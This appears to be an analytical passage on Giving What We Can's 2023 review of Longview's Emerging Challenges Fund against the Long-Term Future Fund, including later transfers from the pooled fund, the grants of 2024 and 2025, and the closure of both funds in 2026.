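Townsend set out the differences so that donors could choose for themselves. The table combines his comparison with figures from the ECF's grant reports and the LTFF manager's account.

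| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 54% of the money in the first two rounds | More AI grants than the ECF |
| Usual recipients | Larger organisations, for projects, staff or other costs | Individuals and newer, smaller projects |
| Number of grants | 9 in two rounds, December 2022 and August 2023 | 263 from March 2022 to March 2023 |
| Average grant | About $82,000 | About $40,000 in 2020 |
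| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Room to improve the process | Less | More |
| Displacement of other funders | More likely | Less likely |

The two funds differ much more in the number of grants they made than in the size of those grants. The LTFF made about five grants a week, so its managers could not have given each one as much attention as Longview gave each of its nine grants. They also had less reason to, because the LTFF's grants were smaller.

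Townsend found that the LTFF published less information than Longview overall but was more even-handed in what it published, so Longview's extra time did not make its public explanations better in every respect.

How likely a grant is to displace other funders depends partly on who receives it. An established research centre can usually approach Open Philanthropy or a donor whom Longview advises, while someone asking for a few months' salary to test an idea has fewer options. Townsend did not necessarily count displacement against the ECF.

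### Why a better process did not settle the matter

Townsend thought there was less room for improvement in Longview's process and execution than in the LTFF's. He did not think this meant the ECF's grants were more cost-effective. He did not explain why, but there are good reasons to be cautious about drawing that conclusion.

GWWC had specifically praised the quality of the LTFF's applicants, and a hurried grantmaker choosing from excellent proposals can do more good than a careful one choosing from ordinary proposals. The reviewers also judged process largely from written records, so a manager who thinks carefully but writes little will look worse than one who records everything, even if they would make the same decisions. Displacement further complicates the comparison, as a made-up example shows.

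Suppose that Longview's closer scrutiny leads to grants that do 10 units of good per $1,000, against 8 for the LTFF's grants. Suppose too that other funders would have covered 80% of the ECF's grants but only 20% of the LTFF's. The better fund for a donor then depends on what those other funders do with the money they save:

| Good done per $1,000 by what the other funders support instead | $1,000 to the ECF | $1,000 to the LTFF |
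|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The two funds do equally well when the other funders' next choice does about 7.3 units of good. GWWC had not estimated any of these numbers for either fund, so it would have had to guess even which fund did better.

Townsend gives a more general explanation for not comparing the value of an extra dollar to each fund. The review had little time and limited access to information, and he found it harder to compare causes and form strong views about marginal grants in catastrophic risk than in global health or animal welfare. Since the LTFF put more emphasis on AI, comparing the funds would have required weighing AI safety against biosecurity and nuclear policy, and the ECF had deliberately avoided taking a firm view on that question.

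The reviewers could perhaps have started by comparing the next grants each fund would make with more money. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives donors fictional but representative examples of projects the Long-Term Future Fund might support at different levels of fundraising. If Longview had supplied its own list of projects just above and below its funding cutoff, an outside expert could have compared the two sets. Townsend does not report asking Longview for such a list.

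### The equal split

GWWC planned to give each fund half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget until its next evaluation. Townsend explained that he had found no clear reason to prefer either fund for the next dollar, and that the pooled fund's donations were unlikely to use up either grantmaker's best opportunities in the short term. The LTFF and Longview, across all its grantmaking, had both shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year, though the ECF itself had granted only $737,000. GWWC might change the shares if its donations became a large part of either grantmaker's budget.

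If two funds have the same expected value and neither is short of good projects, any split between them has the same expected value, including giving everything to one. An equal split ensures that half the money goes to the better fund, but also that half goes to the worse one. It was a reasonable default, but it does not mean the evaluation found the funds equally good.

A commenter named James objected to a similar split in animal welfare, where GWWC divided its pooled fund between EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund and The Humane League. James asked why GWWC did not give everything to the Animal Welfare Fund, whose managers could pass money to The Humane League if they thought that was the best use of it. GWWC replied that it could not justify calling either option better. It said that judging that a fund uses money well is different from deferring to its managers on everything, and that some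 donors trust published evidence more than a grantmaker's judgement.

The reply is at least as strong for catastrophic risks. The ECF emphasised larger, legible organisations, so it would have been a poor way to fund the early-stage researchers the LTFF supported, and giving it the whole budget would have left out much of what the LTFF did. But donors could not rely on published evidence here, since giving to either fund meant trusting its grantmakers.

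In August 2022, before the ECF had made any grants, Townsend wrote that he might share the intuition that some of the LTFF's smaller grants were more cost-effective than the ECF's typical grant would be. He says in a footnote to the evaluation that he no longer holds this view, now that he understands both funds better.

He does not say what changed his mind. If it was mainly the quality of Longview's process, the change fits poorly with his warning that a better process does not imply better grants. If it was something in the grant files, confidentiality may have kept him from explaining it. His original guess was also modest, because it compared *some* LTFF grants with a *typical* ECF grant. The LTFF's best small grants could beat the ECF's average even if the two funds did equally well overall.

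### Was GWWC less confident here than elsewhere?

In 2024 a reader named Huw commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that, after reading the evaluations, he thought GWWC seemed less confident in the ECF and the LTFF than in its choices for global health and animal welfare. He pointed to the long list of limitations in the LTFF review and to the weak claim that GWWC knew of nothing clearly better. GWWC's messaging had helped convince him that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell, and he changed his mind only after looking into the LTFF's grants himself.

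Huw contrasted this with GWWC's decision not to fully recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund. GWWC had found errors and poorly justified inputs in some of that fund's rough calculations, so the fund's grants might have fallen short of its bar of ten times the value of giving cash to poor people. GWWC could find these errors because Founders Pledge had set a numerical bar and done the calculations. Longview had no common measure or fixed bar, so the ECF could not fail in the same way. An evaluator that commits to numbers does give reviewers more to criticise, though part of the difference is that the global health fund also had to compete with GiveWell.

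Townsend, who had by then left GWWC, replied that GWWC tries to help donors have the highest expected impact given their own worldview, which may not be the same as directing them to the most thoroughly vetted option. He said that someone who takes catastrophic risk from AI very seriously would probably still want to give to the LTFF or the ECF, even if they thought these funds evaluated grants less well than GiveWell. He added that the quality of GWWC's recommendations depends on how developed charity evaluation is in each field. GWWC had made the same general point on its website, using animal welfare as an example of a field where evaluation is less developed.

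This answer is good for donors who have already decided that catastrophic risks matter most, but less helpful for those who want Giving What We Can (GWWC) to decide for them. When a reader asked in 2023 what GWWC would tell a donor with $1 million who wanted to defer to it completely, GWWC said it would probably suggest splitting the money equally between its three pooled funds. A third of the money would then go to the field with perhaps the weakest evidence, even though the donor had expressed no view about catastrophic risk.

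Huw suggested GWWC put a small label on riskier options, with a link to an explanation. Townsend saw no easy fix and worried that warning labels might make donors think worse of the funds than they deserved. But a small label with a link seems a fairly mild warning, and Huw's experience was evidence that some readers needed one.

A member of GWWC's staff gave a different defence, arguing that the evaluations would raise standards in every field. GWWC examined several evaluators in each field, so one that improved could overtake one that did not, which would give both a reason to improve. For the ECF and the LTFF, that incentive depended on GWWC comparing them again.

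## What happened to the recommendation and the fund after 2023

### A good reception, mostly for other reviews

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed Giving What We Can's first round of evaluations. Toby, who curated the post for the forum, was glad that evaluators would no longer be the only ones checking their own work. A commenter, Peter, wrote that he had expected "a rubber stamp on the EA ecosystem" but had been wrong, because Giving What We Can had not been lenient with the organisations it examined.

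That praise fits the review of Animal Charity Evaluators better than the review of Longview, and most of the discussion was about animal charities. Animal Charity Evaluators replied at length that marginal cost-effectiveness was harder to estimate than GWWC supposed, and said it wished it had been able to submit evidence on more than three of its recommended charities. Other readers proposed changes to its scoring or questioned GWWC's choice of The Humane League. Longview had received a favourable verdict and had little to dispute. Hardly anyone raised the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) apart from Vasco Grilo, who asked about publishing more grant reasoning, so the warm reception is weak evidence that the Longview review was sound.

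Other organisations planned to use the results. Giv Effektivt, a Danish fundraising organisation, was preparing to expand beyond global health by the summer of 2024 and expected the evaluations to be important to its choices.

### Where the pooled fund's money went

The review had its most direct effect through the Risks and Resilience Fund, which GWWC had promised to split equally between the ECF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the first round distributed $111,248 and £15,807 in early 2024, and the second distributed $100,789 and £66,882 in mid-2024. The table shows the ECF's half of those rounds and the later transfers, which GWWC lists separately.

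| Transfers to the ECF | Dollars | Pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, early 2024 | $55,624 | £7,904 | – |
| Second round, June and July 2024 | $50,394 | £33,441 | – |
| October 2024 to June 2026 | $619,456 | £174,895 | €61,088 |
| Total | $725,474 | £216,240 | €61,088 |

At $1.30 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro, the total is about $1.07 million.

Between October 2024 and July 2026, the two funds received identical totals in each of the three currencies, though some individual payments were uneven. In July 2025, GWWC sent Longview $325,156 and EA Funds nothing. EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and GWWC caught up with a large payment that December.

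The ECF granted more than $3.5 million over its life, according to Longview Philanthropy, so the pooled fund supplied at most about a third of that. Other donors gave to the ECF directly, many through GWWC's website, where the ECF was labelled "Recommended". Some of them may have given because of the review, but GWWC had already recommended the ECF before then, and the published totals do not show who would have given without it.

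Donors might have given some of the $1.07 million without the review. Donors to the pooled fund wanted to reduce catastrophic risks and left the choice of grantmaker to GWWC. If Townsend had rejected the ECF, GWWC would probably have sent much of this money to the LTFF. The review clearly affected who spent the money, but its effect on how much people gave is unknown.

### The grants of 2024 and 2025

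The ECF grew after the review. In 2024 it granted about $1.29 million, compared with $737,000 in its first two rounds combined. Longview Philanthropy lists the 2024 grants as follows.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Six civil society organisations in the EU | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act | $733,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | $210,000 |
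| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Placing technical experts in government | $150,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy | $150,000 |
| Pacific Forum | Unofficial talks between the US and China | $50,000 |

The six European groups had been invited to help draft the AI Act's code of practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Longview thought the ECF suited them because donors could easily understand the work, the groups needed the money quickly, and they had to be credibly independent of any single interest.

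The last reason addresses the worry about fungibility better than most of the early grants did. A group that needs to show it has many backers cannot replace the ECF's money with a cheque from one rich donor. But Longview's staff chose the recipients, as they do for the major donors they advise, so a sceptic could still regard the ECF as a single funder, even though many people give to it.

Longview also marked the projects that its other donors had funded on its recommendation. Five of the eight grants it lists for 2023 have this mark, but only one in the 2024 list does, the grant to Pacific Forum. The 2023 figure fits Townsend's expectation that the ECF would overlap heavily with the rest of Longview's grantmaking. The drop in 2024 suggests that the fund moved towards projects that Longview's other donors were not supporting, which was its stated strategy by 2024. This evidence is only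 suggestive, because the older projects had a year longer to attract a second contribution, and a project with no other Longview donor may still have had an outside funder ready to support it.

Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (November 2025) describes six grants made from "the $1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025". The donor count may include donors from earlier years, since Longview later gave "more than 2,000" as the total for the fund's whole life. GWWC's pooled fund sent the ECF roughly $595,000 between March and October 2025, at the same exchange rates as above. If the $1.5 million includes those transfers, they made up about two-fifths of it.

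The 2025 grants also concentrated on AI. According to Longview Philanthropy, the policy grantees worked on governing advanced AI in the US and Europe and on US-China talks about AI and arms control. The research grantees studied what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up biological misuse, and how rapid progress might affect society. The grants covered biosecurity and nuclear risk mainly where they overlap with AI, whereas these two areas together received 42% of the money in the first two rounds.

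This matters for the recommendation because Townsend had counted the spread across several risks in the ECF's favour. The fund had left itself free to concentrate on one cause if that cause proved clearly better. By 2025 Longview may have concluded, perhaps rightly, that AI was clearly better, but its announcement does not argue for this. Donors who chose the ECF in 2023 as a balanced fund were supporting a different kind of fund two years later.

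### Follow-up without the case against

Townsend had asked Longview for more even-handed public reports and had criticised it for checking forecasts inconsistently. Longview made visible progress on follow-up in its 2024 report, which gave an update on every grant from the previous year, not only those that came up for renewal.

The one-line versions of these updates are not very informative, though. According to Longview, FAR.AI "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI", and the Nuclear Threat Initiative "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". The second is a large claim for a $100,000 grant. Giving What We Can had reported in 2023 that the grant was for a specific project to discourage biological weapons programmes. A donor would want to know what changed in the convention's work and how much the project contributed to the change. Longview says the grant to the Center for Communicable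 Disease Dynamics "supplemented research funding", which describes how the money was used, not what it achieved. None of the eight lines mentions a disappointment or compares a result with a forecast. The absence of disappointments is surprising because Longview expects many of its grants to fail.

GWWC's main advice about communication was to include the case against each new grant. Longview already writes that case for its major donors, but its announcement gives no sign that the report included it. Longview's staff also ask themselves at check-ins whether they would make the same grant again. Publishing a short answer for each old grant would have been more useful than another line about its success.

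Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to their donors instead of publishing them, which it says lets those funds support riskier or confidential projects. That reason applies less to the ECF, because Longview had to be able to make a public case for each of the fund's grantees.

### The second evaluation that never came

GWWC had meant the equal split to last only until its next evaluation, which never took place. Townsend had hoped to use that evaluation to compare the ECF with more options.

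Giving What We Can did not re-evaluate the ECF in its 2024 or 2025 round. When it published its 2025 results, it named the ECF, the LTFF and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund among its next priorities, because it had last examined them in 2023. In February 2026 it still listed the ECF as recommended, for the same four reasons as in 2023. Longview announced the fund's closure later that year.

The ECF did not get a follow-up like the one GWWC gave GiveWell in 2025. GWWC asked whether GiveWell had maintained its standards, and checked one top charity evaluation and two recent grant evaluations. It also revisited the three weaknesses it had found in 2023, one of which was the review of forecasts, and found progress on all of them. A similar check of Longview could have shown whether its uneven investigations had become more consistent, whether staff now compared forecasts with results, and why the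 portfolio had shifted towards AI.

Donors to the pooled fund had been told to expect a choice that followed GWWC's latest research. For catastrophic risks, that research was still the short reviews of 2023, although the ECF's grants had since grown and shifted towards AI. The delay in updating the reviews is understandable for a small research team, and GWWC never hid the date of its review. The 2023 evidence may still be good, and Longview's process may well have improved, but the recommendation became harder to justify with each year that passed without a new review.

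### Why both funds closed

Longview Philanthropy said that running a public fund across several causes well takes "sustained time and attention", and that its comparative advantage is advising major donors. This is believable given the scale of its other work. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the ECF's $1.5 million was about 3% of that. Yet the fund needed its own reports, communications with some 2,000 donors, and grants that met two extra tests. Longview could easily have directed more money through a few conversations with wealthy clients.

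The LTFF closed for different reasons. Its managers decided to step back because they had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the unusual grants they liked best created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. They felt that donors had trusted them in particular, so they closed the fund rather than hand its name to a new team. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds praised its record and launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

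Neither closure shows whether the grants were good. A fund can choose excellent projects and still be a poor use of its managers' time, and Longview kept making grants through its other funds. An organisation can also close a small fund for lack of time without deciding how well it worked.

The closure counts against the founders' hope that the ECF might follow the path of GiveWell. After four years, the fund had granted about $3.5 million. It attracted small donors, but too few to make it a priority for Longview. Townsend had examined whether Longview could choose good grants, but said much less about whether it would want to keep running a public fund.

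### GWWC's plans for 2026 and 2027

Longview suggested that its donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund instead, though it said it had not evaluated this pooled fund in depth. The referral was awkward because both of the funds that the pooled fund supported were closing.

According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the research team wanted to complete several evaluations in 2026, but only one of the eight evaluators it approached, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. Under its older rules, Giving What We Can (GWWC) would have recommended that fund just because Longview managed it, but it now requires an evaluation first. The fund's managers, Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, also helped manage the ECF, so readers should learn something from the new evaluation about people whose work GWWC had recommended since 2023. GWWC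 aimed to have results by December 2026, but it does not appear to have published any by 5 December.

Even a favourable result would fill only part of the gap. GWWC does not expect to put the pooled fund's whole balance into nuclear policy, because the fund's donors disagree about which risks matter most. It plans a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to include its Transformative AI Fund, which will have made some grants by then. GWWC decided that its review of the LTFF could not be applied to this successor, since the new fund has a different team and scope. That seems right. The new fund supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI, so it could not serve as a balanced default either.

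In the meantime, GWWC divided donations as follows:

- Money that arrived before October 2026 goes to the final grant rounds of the ECF and the LTFF, both planned for late 2026. Longview also promised a last report on the ECF before the end of the year.
- Money that arrives from October onwards may go partly to the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund if GWWC decides to rely on it. The rest waits for the 2027 evaluations.

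GWWC prefers this delay to a less informed choice. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon might disagree. EA Funds, which was raising money for its new fund, cites an argument that whether enough organisations exist to use the philanthropic money it expects from AI wealth depends largely on the next 12 to 18 months. Donors who find this persuasive can give now to the Transformative AI Fund or to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which GWWC had hoped to examine in 2024. GWWC hosts both funds on its website but doesn't recommend either.

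Giving What We Can also accepts that it may not find an evaluator it can rely on in the 2027 round. Its researchers would then choose projects themselves, in consultation with experts, until they found such an evaluator.
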